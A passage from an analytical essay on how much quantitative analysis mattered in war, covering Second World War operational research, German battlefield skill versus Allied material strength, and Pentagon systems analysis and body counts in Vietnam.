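Lloyd and colleagues simulated such an attack on convoy SC 107, which had 42 merchant ships. In the real battle, 14 U-boats sank 15 of them over several days in November 1942, or 1.07 per U-boat. In the simulation, 16 U-boats fired 64 torpedoes in about a minute and sank 29 ships, or 1.81 per U-boat. Each torpedo sank about as many ships as in the real battle, so the gain came from firing more torpedoes. On 17 real patrols that Lloyd and colleagues checked, U-boats fired only 12 percent of their torpedoes. Another 47 percent stayed unused aboard U-boats whose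 groups did attack convoys.

The simulation assumes that every U-boat gets into position unnoticed and that the escorts do nothing to stop the salvo. That is plausible for SC 107, whose escorts mostly lacked radar that could detect U-boats at night, but less so for later convoys. Simulated salvos also did no better than the real attacks against a small convoy of nine tankers. Lloyd and colleagues think the tactic could have increased sinkings until well into 1943, but they don't think it would have won the battle for Germany.

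A German research group might not have persuaded Admiral Dönitz to have crews fire from a distance under a local leader. He insisted on directing attacks from shore, and Nazi propaganda celebrated individual commanders who attacked at close range.

### More flying from the same aircraft

Coastal Command also wanted more flying hours from its aircraft. It had assigned mechanics according to how many aircraft a squadron owned, although the mechanics' workload depended on how much those aircraft flew. The researchers noticed that keeping as many aircraft as possible ready to fly left some idle, so it was not necessarily best.

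The biologist C. Gordon supervised a trial with No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers. The squadron increased its flying until one aircraft was always waiting for mechanics, so the mechanics always had work. One observer recorded the state of each aircraft every half hour. In three of the trial's five months, the squadron flew 61 percent more per aircraft than its own previous record, and 79 percent more than the best average of any other squadron.

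The gain is smaller than the doubling that popular accounts often mention, but it is still large given that it took only an observer, some planning, and extra fuel and parts. The maintenance organization hardly changed, so better planning is the most likely explanation. However, the evidence comes from one squadron that knew headquarters was watching, and the figures leave out the two weaker months.

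### Shells per aircraft

The most dramatic claim about Blackett's anti-aircraft group is harder to confirm. According to a blog post, *operations research* (2019), gunners fired an average of more than 20,000 shells for each aircraft they shot down when the Battle of Britain began, but only 4,000 in 1941 with the group's help. The battle began in July 1940, and figures in the 6th Anti-Aircraft Division's *Some Problems and Achievements of Anti-Aircraft Gunnery during the Battle of Britain* (1941) show that British gunners claimed one aircraft for every 344 rounds that month, every 232 in August and every 1,798 in September. Gunners exaggerated their successes in busy periods, but the July figure would fit with 20,000 only if they claimed almost sixty times as many aircraft as they shot down.

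The jump in September probably reflects the start of heavy night raids. In the first fourteen months of the war, the division's heavy guns fired 298 rounds per claimed aircraft at targets they could see and 2,444 at targets they couldn't. If the figure of 20,000 is right, it may describe night firing that autumn, when Blackett's group began working out how gunners could use radar readings to predict an aircraft's path. A fivefold improvement is plausible, but the division also went from 21 gun-laying radar sets in August 1940 to 35 by October, and its crews were getting more practice. The researchers' share of the gain is therefore unknown.

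### Where should the Liberators go?

The American B-24 Liberator was one of the few aircraft that could protect convoys in the middle of the Atlantic, but it could also bomb Germany. In early 1943 Blackett estimated what one Liberator could achieve over the ocean. MacKay (2023), in *Slide-Rule Strategy*, works through the calculation:

- Convoys without air cover lost 75 ships in 43 days, or 1.74 a day.
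- Convoys with air cover lost 24 ships in 38 days, or 0.63 a day, so the aircraft saved about 1.1 ships a day.
- The cover took 147 flights, or about 3.5 for each ship saved.
- A Liberator lasted about 45 flights, so it saved about 13 ships.
- It would also sink about one U-boat, which Blackett counted as saving another three ships.

In total, each Liberator saved 16 ships. The U-boat groups were about the same size with and without air cover, which makes the comparison fairer. But aircraft may have flown more often in good weather or closer to land, and convoys might have lost fewer ships in those conditions anyway. Even if this explains half the difference in losses, each Liberator would still have saved nearly ten ships.

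Morse and Kimball compare several uses of aircraft in the second half of 1942:

| Use | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Protecting convoys under threat | 30 |
| Hunting U-boats as they crossed the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | 1 |

The first figure agrees with Blackett's, possibly because both are based on data from the same convoys. Protecting convoys under threat saved ten times as many ships per flight as escorting every convoy, because U-boats threatened convoys only about a tenth of the time. Intercepted radio messages helped the British identify the threatened convoys, so intelligence made the aircraft much more valuable.

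### Advice that commanders rejected

Critics dismissed Blackett's calculation as "slide rule strategy". Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, replied that there were so many U-boats that the extra aircraft would make a negligible difference. MacKay points out that Harris offered no supporting calculation. The naval and air staffs did accept Blackett's reasoning and asked for more aircraft. But the Naval Submarine League concludes that his analyses did little to overcome rivalries between the services, and that the aircraft went to roughly the right places only because the Americans insisted.

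The larger dispute was over bombing German cities. In March 1942 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that bombing could make about a third of Germans homeless. Henry Tizard, another senior adviser, thought Cherwell's estimate of the destruction was five times too high, and Blackett thought six times. The government went ahead. German arms production kept rising until the summer of 1944, which supports the critics, although it might have risen faster without the bombing.

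Both sides in this dispute used numbers. They could draw on past raids to argue about how many houses a ton of bombs destroyed, but they had no past campaign from which to judge whether homelessness on that scale would make Germany stop fighting.

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked in Bomber Command's own research section, told Web of Stories that it had about fifty people at its peak, roughly twice as many as Coastal Command's. The section helped with navigation, radar and tactics. But Dyson said its chief never told Harris anything Harris didn't want to hear, and that Bomber Command needed somebody to explain that its basic strategy was wrong, as Blackett would have done. By his account, which is one man's recollection from decades later, the larger staff didn't help with the most important decision.

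The researchers were sometimes wrong. In 1941 Coastal Command's operational research section was pessimistic about a new bombsight that later became the only successful visual sight for low-level attacks.

### How soon did the gains run out?

The early gains were large partly because nobody had followed up on simple observations. A December 1939 paper had already made Williams's point about U-boats near the surface, but the depth settings stayed the same. The soldiers waiting to wash their mess kits could probably see the problem too, but they couldn't reassign the tubs. Morse and Kimball say the convoy study would have achieved nothing if it had gone to anyone except the authority that controlled convoys.

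The researchers also had records of thousands of similar flights and could see within months whether a change worked. They could do much less with rare events. In the summer of 1943, U-boats began fighting aircraft from the surface, but they probably shot down no more than 25 in three months, too few for useful statistics.

Morse and Kimball compared actual performance with the theoretical best to judge how much room was left for improvement. An aircraft that flies at 150 knots and can see a U-boat 10 miles away on either side could search 3,000 square miles an hour. Over the Bay of Biscay the real figure was about 300 at best, so it was worth looking for the cause. In some areas, American submarines looking for merchant ships already searched about as much ocean as they could, so better lookouts would have added little. Morse and Kimball's rule of thumb was that once performance was within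 a factor of three of the best possible, working on the details was unlikely to bring a significant gain.

By that rule, Coastal Command had fixed most of the errors in its attacks within about three years. When 2 or 3 percent of attacks succeeded, raising the success rate to 100 percent would have been a 30- to 50-fold improvement, but at 40 percent it would have been only a 2.5-fold improvement. Analysts also came to predict smaller gains. They expected the shallower depth setting to at least triple the chance of success, but in early 1943 they expected wider spacing between depth charges to raise it by only about 35 percent.

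But German countermeasures kept creating new problems. In late summer 1942, U-boats in the Bay of Biscay began carrying receivers that detected British aircraft's radar, and the area each aircraft effectively searched fell to about a fifth of its previous size. It recovered by mid-1943 after British aircraft switched to a shorter wavelength, then fell again when the Germans built receivers for that wavelength.

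In 1944 the Germans introduced the schnorkel, a breathing tube that let U-boats recharge their batteries underwater. Radar could detect it from only about a third as far away as a surfaced U-boat, and rough seas could hide it altogether. The researchers could measure how rarely aircraft found it, but better tactics weren't enough. Coastal Command turned to floating microphones and homing torpedoes, and the war ended before anyone had made radar reliable against the schnorkel.

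## Why did German battlefield skill not win the world wars?

The Allied codebreakers and operational researchers worked for the side that was also building more ships and aircraft, so it is hard to separate the effects of their thinking from those of the equipment. The German army is the usual example of the opposite situation, because it had fewer soldiers and less equipment than its enemies for most of both world wars. Many historians think it fought better than they did, but it lost both wars.

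### How much better did German soldiers fight?

The best-known estimate comes from Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel who developed a mathematical model of battle. According to the Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, the model adds up scores for each side's weapons, then adjusts the totals for circumstances such as terrain, air superiority and which side is defending. Dupuy compared the result this predicted with the actual result, which he scored by casualties, ground gained and whether each side achieved its mission. An army that did 20 percent better than predicted had a combat effectiveness of 1.2.

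Dupuy applied the model to about eighty engagements in Italy and northwestern Europe, mostly from 1943 and 1944. He concluded that 100 German soldiers were as effective in combat as about 120 British or American ones. He thought the gap with Soviet soldiers was larger, but he had much poorer records for the Eastern Front.

Dupuy's figure, like total factor productivity, is the part of the results that the measured inputs don't explain. It includes training and leadership, but also every error in the rest of the model. For example, he multiplied a defender's strength by 1.5 if it had prepared its positions, and the Germans were usually defending. If the right number was 1.8, their 20 percent edge in those battles would disappear, because 1.5 × 1.2 is 1.8. The same correction would increase the Germans' edge when they attacked. Dupuy found an edge there too, but he had fewer German attacks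 to study.

Critics also objected to Dupuy's choice of battles. John Sloan Brown, an American officer and historian, argued in 1986 that the sample compared too many of Germany's elite armored and parachute divisions with ordinary Allied ones, which Dupuy disputed. NYMAS's *The GI Offensive in Europe* summarizes the view of the historian Russell Weigley, who thought American generals were inexperienced and their divisions too light for a war of attrition, but that they had the material resources to "rumble to victory". Peter Mansoor, whose book has the same title, replies that American divisions improved quickly and were more effective than German ones by the end of the war, when Germany was filling its divisions with hastily trained men. A modest German edge over much of the war is plausible, but 20 percent is only a rough estimate.

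In *Fighting Power* (1982), the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld attributed the German army's edge to its organization. German recruits trained together and traveled to the front in groups, usually to a division from their home region. The American army sent replacements individually, so a new soldier might go into battle among strangers. German commanders also told their subordinates what to achieve and left them to decide how. In van Creveld's view, the American army managed its soldiers too much like interchangeable parts. Bunk places the book at the center of the American army's debates about effectiveness after Vietnam.

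But the Americans had reasons for their system. An army fighting across an ocean needs many people to move supplies, and individual replacements let it keep its few divisions in action. Good organization was also only part of the reason for German cohesion. German military courts had at least 15,000 soldiers executed during the war, while the United States executed one for desertion. Dupuy's measure can't separate the effects of good leadership from those of fear.

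### The material balance

In the First World War the Allies mobilized 1.6 times as many soldiers as Germany and its partners. They also built 2.6 times as many aircraft and 89 times as many tanks, though fewer artillery guns. For the Second World War, the economic historian Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compared the great powers' GDP:

| Year | Allied GDP relative to Axis GDP | Soviet GDP relative to German GDP |
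|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

These figures include Harrison's correction to Soviet GDP, published in *Economics of WW2*. The Allied totals count the United States and the Soviet Union even before they entered the war. After France surrendered in 1940, Britain was fighting Germany and Italy with a little over half their combined GDP, not counting its empire.

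The Allies had an even larger lead in weapons than in GDP. Harrison gives these totals for 1942 to 1944:

| Weapon | Allies | Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 184,200 | 39,600 | 4.7 |
| Combat aircraft | 299,500 | 114,600 | 2.6 |
| Major naval vessels | 7,461 | 1,359 | 5.5 |

Germany increased its production of tanks and self-propelled guns from 6,200 in 1942 to 18,300 in 1944. According to a New York Review of Books essay on the Allied victory, this made little difference in the end because the gap in resources was too large.

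GDP doesn't explain everything, however. The Soviet economy was smaller than Germany's from 1941 to 1944, yet from 1942 to 1944 it produced 77,500 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 35,200. The Soviets weren't devoting a larger share of their income to the war, but they spent about two thirds of their weapons budget on ground forces, while Germany spent about one third, which partly explains the difference.

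### Equipment that never reached the front

The historian Phillips O'Brien argues that the Allies destroyed more than half of the Axis's equipment before it reached a traditional battlefield. In a VoxEU column, he points out that aircraft made up half or more of German weapons production, while tanks made up closer to 5 percent than 10.

O'Brien's count of losses includes weapons that Germany and Japan never built because the Allies had cut off raw materials or bombed factories. Anglo-American bombing left German aircraft production 10 percent below plan in the second half of 1943. Other aircraft crashed on the way to the front because of bad weather, manufacturing faults or poorly trained pilots. The Axis eventually lost as many aircraft this way as in combat.

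Land battles destroyed little equipment by comparison. According to From Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview*, O'Brien puts German tank losses at Kursk, the huge battle of July 1943, at about 0.2 percent of Germany's annual output of all armaments. Germany lost about 350 armored vehicles in the ten worst days and built more than 12,000 that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. Those losses were about 3 percent of the year's armored vehicles, or eleven days' production.

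Harrison (2015), in *World War II*, accepts much of this but thinks O'Brien may go too far. Counting equipment leaves out soldiers and territory. Germany lost 800,000 men and 2,000 tanks at Stalingrad, and the men were harder to replace. If Germany had defeated the Soviet Union, the air and sea war would also have become much harder for the other Allies.

O'Brien's argument still helps explain why German skill achieved so little late in the war. Expert crews could do little with tanks that had no fuel. Fuel shortages also made new pilots less skilled, because Germany had to cut back their training. By late 1944, new German fighter pilots had about a third as many flying hours as new British and American ones.

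### France in 1940

When Germany attacked in the west on May 10, 1940, the two sides had similar numbers of divisions. The Allies had more tanks and artillery, while Germany had more aircraft at the front. By Harrison's figures, Britain and France together had about 1.2 times Germany's GDP in 1939.

The Germans originally planned to make their main attack through central Belgium, where the Allies expected it. In January, a German plane carrying part of the plan made a forced landing in Belgium. The Germans eventually adopted a proposal by General Erich von Manstein to send most of their tanks through the Ardennes, a hilly forest farther south. French planners had expected the forest to delay an attack long enough for reinforcements to arrive. Meanwhile, a German advance into the Netherlands and northern Belgium drew the best French and British troops north, including the army that had been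 France's main reserve.

The plan needed luck, because columns of German vehicles were stuck in traffic jams more than 100 miles long in the Ardennes, and heavy bombing could have wrecked them. Allied pilots saw the columns, but their commanders didn't treat them as the main attack. On May 13 the Germans crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, where one of the defending divisions consisted largely of older reservists and soon panicked. German tanks reached the English Channel a week later and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on June 22, six weeks after the attack began.

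Planning decided where each side was strong, and this mattered more than their total numbers. But some German generals had considered Manstein's idea reckless, and one success doesn't show whether it had a 30 or an 80 percent chance of working. France also had no large reserve left to repair its mistake.

The victory brought Germany resources as well as territory. By 1942 the Axis controlled lands whose prewar GDP was about twice that of its original territory. The Allies' lead in prewar GDP was then only 1.3 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 without China. But the conquests were worth less than their prewar GDP suggests. According to Harrison, Germany extracted 30 to 40 percent of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, and far less from most of eastern Europe. France's GDP fell by half between 1939 and 1944.

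### The spring offensives of 1918

In the spring of 1918 Germany had a brief advantage in the west. Russia had left the war, which allowed Germany to move dozens of divisions from the east, and few American troops had arrived. The Germans also had better methods for attacking trenches. Earlier bombardments had lasted for days, which gave the defenders time to bring up reserves, but the Germans now fired more than a million shells in five hours. Small groups of infantry then slipped past the strongest positions and left them for the troops behind to attack.

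The first offensive, Operation Michael, began in thick fog on March 21. It gained up to 40 miles in two weeks, on a front where earlier attacks had taken months to gain a few. But the infantry moved on foot, and horses had to drag their guns and food across ground that earlier battles had ruined. The Allies brought in reserves by train and truck. Germany had about a quarter as many trucks as the Allies, and many ran on iron tires for lack of rubber. The attack stopped short of Amiens, a railway center the British army depended on.

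Shortages were only part of the problem. Erich Ludendorff, who directed the offensives, planned to break the front first and decide later what to do with the gap. He kept redirecting the attack to wherever it was going well. Some historians think concentrating on Amiens from the start might have crippled British supply. Instead Germany launched four more offensives by July and lost close to a million men in all, including many of its best assault troops. By then more than 250,000 Americans were arriving every month.

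In 1918, the Germans opened a gap through skill but lacked the machines to exploit it. In 1940, they used many of the same ideas, including surprise and bypassing strongpoints, but their leading units had engines and radios and could move faster than the French could send reserves. The Allies also had plenty of machines, but had sent many of them to the wrong place. In both campaigns, skill and equipment were complements, like Amodei's pilots and planes.

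### Does the use of forces matter more than their size?

According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted theories of victory into three groups, which explain it by greater numbers, better technology or the way an army uses its forces. Biddle's book *Military Power* (2004) argues that the use of forces has mattered most since 1900. A review, *Military Power* (2005), describes his theory as a more modest claim that the use of forces matters as much as numbers or technology.

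Modern weapons kill almost anyone who moves in the open, so Biddle argues that an army can survive by spreading out, using cover, and having some units fire at the enemy while others advance. It also needs to defend in depth and keep reserves. Biddle calls this combination the modern system. An army that masters the system is fairly safe even from much better weapons, while a larger army that hasn't may lose its numerical advantage before it can use that advantage.

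The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* lists Biddle's three main cases. Operation Michael broke through although the Germans had few tanks and only a moderate overall advantage in numbers. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked near Caen in Normandy with over a thousand tanks after a raid by about two thousand bombers, but gained only about seven miles against a deep defense. In the 1991 Gulf War, most published forecasts of American losses were more than ten times too high. Biddle attributes the low losses to serious Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, which American technology could exploit.

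Goodwood is good evidence that skillful defenders can stop a much stronger attacker in one place. But it also kept German tanks near Caen, and a week later the Americans broke through farther west, where the defense was weaker. The Allies had enough forces to keep attacking after one attack failed, while the Germans could not defend every part of the front equally well.

Statistical studies of whole wars give more support to material strength as an explanation. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability, and found that capability was the most consistent predictor of victory in wars between states. Rotte and Schmidt's finding that superior numbers were associated with success in battle also supports this explanation.

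Biddle found that standard measures of resources predict results little better than a coin toss. This may be partly because the weaker side tends to fight only when it has some other advantage, such as determination or good terrain. The same problem affects estimates of the decisiveness parameter m. Some of Biddle's tests also use the ratio of the two sides' casualties, which measures how well each soldier fights, but a large army can lose more men than its enemy in every battle and still win the war.

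Wealth and skill are also hard to separate. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the army of the more economically developed country tended to inflict more casualties for each one it suffered, even after allowing for differences in schooling, culture and troop numbers. Richer countries can afford more fuel and ammunition for training and have more experienced managers and technicians. Some of what looks like superior skill may therefore come from material strength.

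### Skill above the battlefield

The German army's reputation rests mainly on tactics (how units fight) and operations (how commanders move armies during a campaign). Germany was much weaker at strategy, intelligence and logistics. In August 1941, two months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Moscow was about 600 miles from the border, four times as far as the army had advanced from Sedan to the Channel in 1940, and supplies ran short long before the troops neared the city. That December Germany declared war on the United States, whose GDP was more than two and a half times its own. Germany also kept trusting its Enigma cipher machines while the British were reading the messages.

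Germany made a similar mistake in the First World War, when its naval staff made a careful calculation but misjudged how Germany's enemies would respond. In December 1916 the head of the naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, predicted that Britain would have to make peace within five months if U-boats sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month. The U-boats reached that rate for several months in 1917, but Britain introduced convoys, grew more food and kept fighting. The campaign also brought the United States into the war.

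The German record therefore doesn't test the value of good thinking at every level. Better strategists might have avoided war with the Soviet Union or the United States and kept some of Germany's early conquests. But once Germany was fighting both of those countries as well as Britain, perhaps no strategy could have won.

Allied material strength also depended on thinking. In 1941 the Soviets moved more than 1,500 large factories east, out of reach of the German army. Soviet engineers then simplified the T-34 tank, roughly halving the labor needed to build it by 1943. In 1942 the American economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan used new statistics on national income to show that the armed forces were ordering more than the economy could make. After a bitter dispute, the military chiefs cut the program for 1943 from about $93 billion to $80 billion. Otherwise, factories might have built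 tanks with no engines and started ships they lacked the steel to finish.

In his later work, O'Brien treats the ability to make the most advanced equipment in very large numbers as the basis of a state's power, according to The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises*. Making such equipment requires engineers and planners as well as steel.

### How large an edge would Germany have needed?

In 1944 the Allies had 1.9 times as many people in their armed forces as the Axis. If each Axis soldier was worth 1.2 opponents, the Allies were still about 1.6 times as strong, before counting their extra tanks and aircraft. This applies Dupuy's estimate for German soldiers to Japan's as well. To make up for numbers alone, Axis soldiers would have had to be 1.9 times as effective as their opponents by Dupuy's measure, or 3.6 times as effective by Lanchester's square law.

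Harrison thinks German and Japanese forces could have kept winning throughout the war if the two sides had been equal in quantity. He points out that the British and Americans built up a three-to-one advantage before their decisive offensives. They may not have needed all of it, since commanders who can get a large margin usually want one, but it suggests that defeating the Axis took far more resources because of its skill.

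The Allies also needed time to turn their wealth into weapons. The United States spent 2 percent of its national income on the military in 1940 and 42 percent in 1944. The English Channel protected Britain in the meantime, and the Soviet Union could lose millions of men and retreat hundreds of miles without collapsing. France had factories and an empire too, but it lost the war before it could make much use of them.

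## Why did quantitative analysis not bring victory in Vietnam?

Germany had skilled soldiers but lacked equipment. The United States had plenty of equipment and many analysts at the Pentagon, but it still lost in Vietnam. Moïse's *The War in Numbers* reports that American aircraft used 6.7 million tons of munitions in Indochina, more than twice what the United States and Britain together dropped on Europe in the Second World War. About twenty communist soldiers died for every American. But the communists conquered South Vietnam in April 1975, two years after American forces withdrew.

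### McNamara's Pentagon

Before Robert McNamara served as US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, he used statistics to help manage air operations in the Second World War and became president of Ford. At the Defense Department, he filled his staff with young analysts, nicknamed the "whiz kids", many of them from RAND, a research organization that worked for the air force. One of the analysts, the economist Alain Enthoven, took charge of systems analysis in 1961 and became an assistant secretary of defense in 1965, according to the LBJ Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968). Systems analysis compares whole programs or strategies by their cost and measured effect.

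McNamara also introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, which Enthoven and Smith (1971) describe in *How Much Is Enough?* The armed services had largely planned their budgets separately, and a new weapon could look cheap because officials saw only its first-year cost. The new system grouped spending by purpose and projected it several years ahead. The navy's missile submarines and the air force's missiles and bombers now appeared in the same program, so officials could ask which served that purpose at the lowest cost.

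This worked well for choosing nuclear forces. The State Department's *Editorial Note* cites the office's estimate that 200 megatons delivered on the Soviet Union would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry. Doubling 400 megatons to 800 would raise the industrial damage only from 76 to 77 percent. Such figures helped McNamara hold the Minuteman missile force at 1,000 when the air force wanted more. The office also questioned the claim that the Soviet army had 175 full-strength divisions. The Soviet army had about twice as many soldiers as the American army but supposedly more than ten times as many divisions, so many of them had to be small or mostly empty.

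The damage estimates depended on the weapons' power and where people and factories were. They didn't depend on whether Soviet citizens liked their government.

### Bodies, strength and hamlets

In a guerrilla war, armies can't measure progress by the movement of a front line, so the Americans counted other things. In 1964 they began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons. The patrols responded by going where fishing boats were crowded together, even if smugglers were more likely to be elsewhere.

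The most important number was the body count. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, pursued attrition, which McNamara describes in his memoir *In Retrospect* as an effort to inflict ever more casualties. Westmoreland hoped to reach the "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them. This calculation is very sensitive to error. If the enemy replaces 9,000 soldiers a month and is reported to lose 10,000, its army appears to be shrinking, but if it really loses 9,000, its army stays the same size.

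Troops counted the bodies they found after a battle. Headquarters added 28, and later 35, for every 100 known dead to account for wounded enemy soldiers who would die or be permanently disabled. Officers needed high counts to win promotion, and many counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers or made numbers up. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the Gulf War, recalled superiors telling officers to invent a figure.

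The United States claimed to have killed 851,000 communist soldiers from 1965 to 1972. Moïse thinks the total may not have been too high, because many died from bombing, shelling or disease where no American could count them. Vietnam later gave a rough figure of 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war. But even if the errors canceled out in the total, they made the counts useless for comparing units or tactics, since an officer who lied would seem more effective than one who didn't.

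The estimates of enemy strength were worse. From May 1966 to October 1967, the official count of guerrillas and militia stayed at 112,760. In 1967 the CIA and some military analysts wanted to raise the estimate of total enemy strength from just under 300,000 to well over 400,000. Westmoreland worried about how the press and the president would react, and his headquarters instead dropped the militia and political workers from the total. The headquarters also counted 55,744 North Vietnamese regulars in the South at the end of January 1968, just as the communists launched the Tet Offensive against cities across the country. By July it admitted the number had been 93,501.

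McNamara had put similar pressure on analysts himself. In October 1963 State Department staff used his preferred statistics to show that the war was going badly, and he asked the secretary of state to make sure this never happened again. By December he had accepted their conclusion.

The Hamlet Evaluation System, introduced in 1967, measured control of the countryside. American district advisers graded each hamlet from A (secure, with good public services) to E (dominated by the insurgents at night), with a separate category for hamlets that the communists fully controlled. The advisers' careers benefited from good grades, and South Vietnam left some communist-held hamlets off its lists. Moïse nevertheless considers these grades more realistic than the body count. The share of hamlets graded A, B or C rose from 40 percent in January 1967 to 81 percent three years later, but fewer than 4 percent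 had an A.

### Did bombing make hamlets more secure?

American planners also used the hamlet grades to help choose where to bomb, which later allowed researchers to measure the bombing's effects. Planners tended to bomb places where the insurgency was already strong, so comparing bombed with unbombed hamlets would be misleading. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, based a better comparison on how a computer rounded numbers.

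Advisers had graded hamlets subjectively, but the grades proved unreliable, so from 1969 the advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet instead. A computer sorted most of the answers into 19 groups and calculated a score from 1 to 5 for each group. It used probabilities that military officers had estimated in a survey, such as how likely a certain answer was for a very secure hamlet. It then rounded each score to a whole number and combined the rounded scores into one grade. A score of 4.4999 became 4 and a score of 4.5001 became 5, so two almost identical hamlets could receive different grades. Planners saw only the final grade. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores from old data tapes and documents.

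A hamlet that barely earned an A had about a 5 percent chance of being hit in a given month, while one that just missed an A had about a 10 percent chance. Across all grades, hamlets suffered air or artillery strikes in an average of 26 percent of months until the Americans withdrew. That share was 4.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cutoff than for those just above it. Hamlets on either side of the cutoffs had been similar beforehand. In 1969, when the computer calculated grades but planners didn't yet receive them, falling below a cutoff made no difference to later bombing.

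Dell and Querubin used these small differences to estimate the effect of going from no bombing to the average amount:

| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Insurgents' political organization is active | 25% | +25 |
| Armed insurgents are present in a given month | 19% | +15 |
| Insurgents attack officials, local forces or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 |
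| Local government collects taxes regularly | 70% | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee are filled | 84% | −21 |
| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 |
| People take part in noncommunist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

Bombing therefore strengthened the insurgents and weakened the government it was supposed to help. It also lowered a hamlet's next grade, which made more bombing likely. Dell and Querubin suspect bombing backfired mainly because civilian deaths made people angry. Half the bombs from a common type of aircraft landed more than 447 feet from the target, and many guerrillas lived among other villagers. Neighboring hamlets didn't become more secure either, so there is little sign that bombing one village frightened others into cooperating.

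The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The increase in guerrilla squads could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points, and the table's figures depend on the assumption that the effect of a small difference in bombing can be scaled up sixfold. The results also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade. Strikes based on good intelligence about a particular enemy base may have worked better.

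Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower and large raids south of the boundary, while the Marines to the north placed small units in villages and built schools and clinics. Within 25 kilometers of the boundary, hamlets on the Marine side were 56 percentage points less likely to have armed insurgents present and 48 points less likely to be attacked. The insurgents' political organization was about equally common on both sides. In surveys covering a wider area, people in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans.

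The two services differed in other ways. For example, Marine officers could spend a full year in combat posts, while Army officers spent six months. But soldiers in the two services had similar test scores, and insurgent attacks had been about equally common in their areas before the Marines arrived, so the difference in strategy is probably a large part of the explanation.

### Who started the firefights?

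Enthoven and Smith argue in the analysts' defense that their office had no role in the war before mid-1965 and little influence afterward over how commanders fought it. They believe the war suffered from too little analysis.

The office's own studies support them. From 1967 to 1972 it published a regular report and sent about 350 copies of each issue to readers including the White House and military headquarters in Vietnam. Thayer (1975) collected every article in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*. An article from May 1967 examined 56 firefights from the previous year. The enemy had attacked or ambushed the Americans in 66 percent of them, and had the advantage of surprise in another 12 percent. The article concluded that attrition couldn't succeed, because the enemy could avoid combat whenever its losses became too high.

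In September 1968, the office compared monthly deaths with the number of attacks and operations since January 1966. Enemy attacks accounted for 84 percent of the variation in enemy deaths and 87 percent of the variation in American deaths. The number of large operations by American and South Vietnamese forces accounted for almost none. The Army staff objected that the comparison was unfair, because an enemy attack always involved fighting, while an allied operation might include a dozen fights or none. The objection was reasonable, and when the office instead counted the days that allied battalions spent on operations, these accounted for 39 percent of the variation in enemy deaths.

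A third study, from May 1969, avoided this problem by examining 68 individual engagements. The enemy had started 68 percent of them, and those fights accounted for 77 percent of enemy deaths. The sample was small and included unusually large battles. But if it was roughly representative, doubling the number of fights Americans started would have raised enemy losses by only about 23 percent, and the enemy could have offset that increase by starting about 30 percent fewer fights.

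The analysts also revised their conclusions when the data changed. In January 1970, they reported that the United States had gained moderate control over both sides' losses since the 1968 offensives, and that the enemy had almost lost its ability to increase American deaths, though it could still limit its own.

### Bad analysis, ignored analysis or an unreachable aim?

Bad numbers did damage, especially by hiding the enemy's strength before Tet. A later RAND report blames poor information in the Pentagon on competition between groups for resources, which it compares to guerrilla warfare. But even without perfect data, fifty-six well-described firefights were enough to raise serious doubts about attrition.

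Leaders often ignored good analysis. In October 1966 McNamara told President Lyndon Johnson in a secret memorandum, *Actions Recommended for Vietnam*, that he saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon". He thought the enemy planned to keep the Americans busy and wait them out. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes how he then led an attempt to reduce the bombing of North Vietnam while military leaders wanted to expand it. Westmoreland's assessment at the end of 1967, quoted in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 c*, still reported steady progress. McNamara left office in early 1968, and the tonnage dropped on South Vietnam rose by two thirds that year.

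Robert Komer, who ran the American program to win control of the countryside, wrote *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972), which blamed the failure to win on agencies that kept doing what they already knew how to do. The Army's reliance on firepower, which had worked against Germany, fits his argument.

The political aim, a South Vietnamese government that could survive without American troops, was harder still. In a memorandum reprinted in *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study*, McNamara admitted that the Americans had "not found the formula" for inspiring the South Vietnamese to act effectively. Better hamlet grades didn't solve this problem, and they couldn't predict whether South Vietnam's army would withstand the North Vietnamese divisions that eventually defeated it with tanks and artillery. Harry Summers, an Army colonel whose book the Army War College (1982) adopted for teaching,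 thought the United States had misunderstood the war by concentrating on guerrillas instead of North Vietnam. If he was right, a better strategy might have won the war, but improving the body counts would not have produced one.

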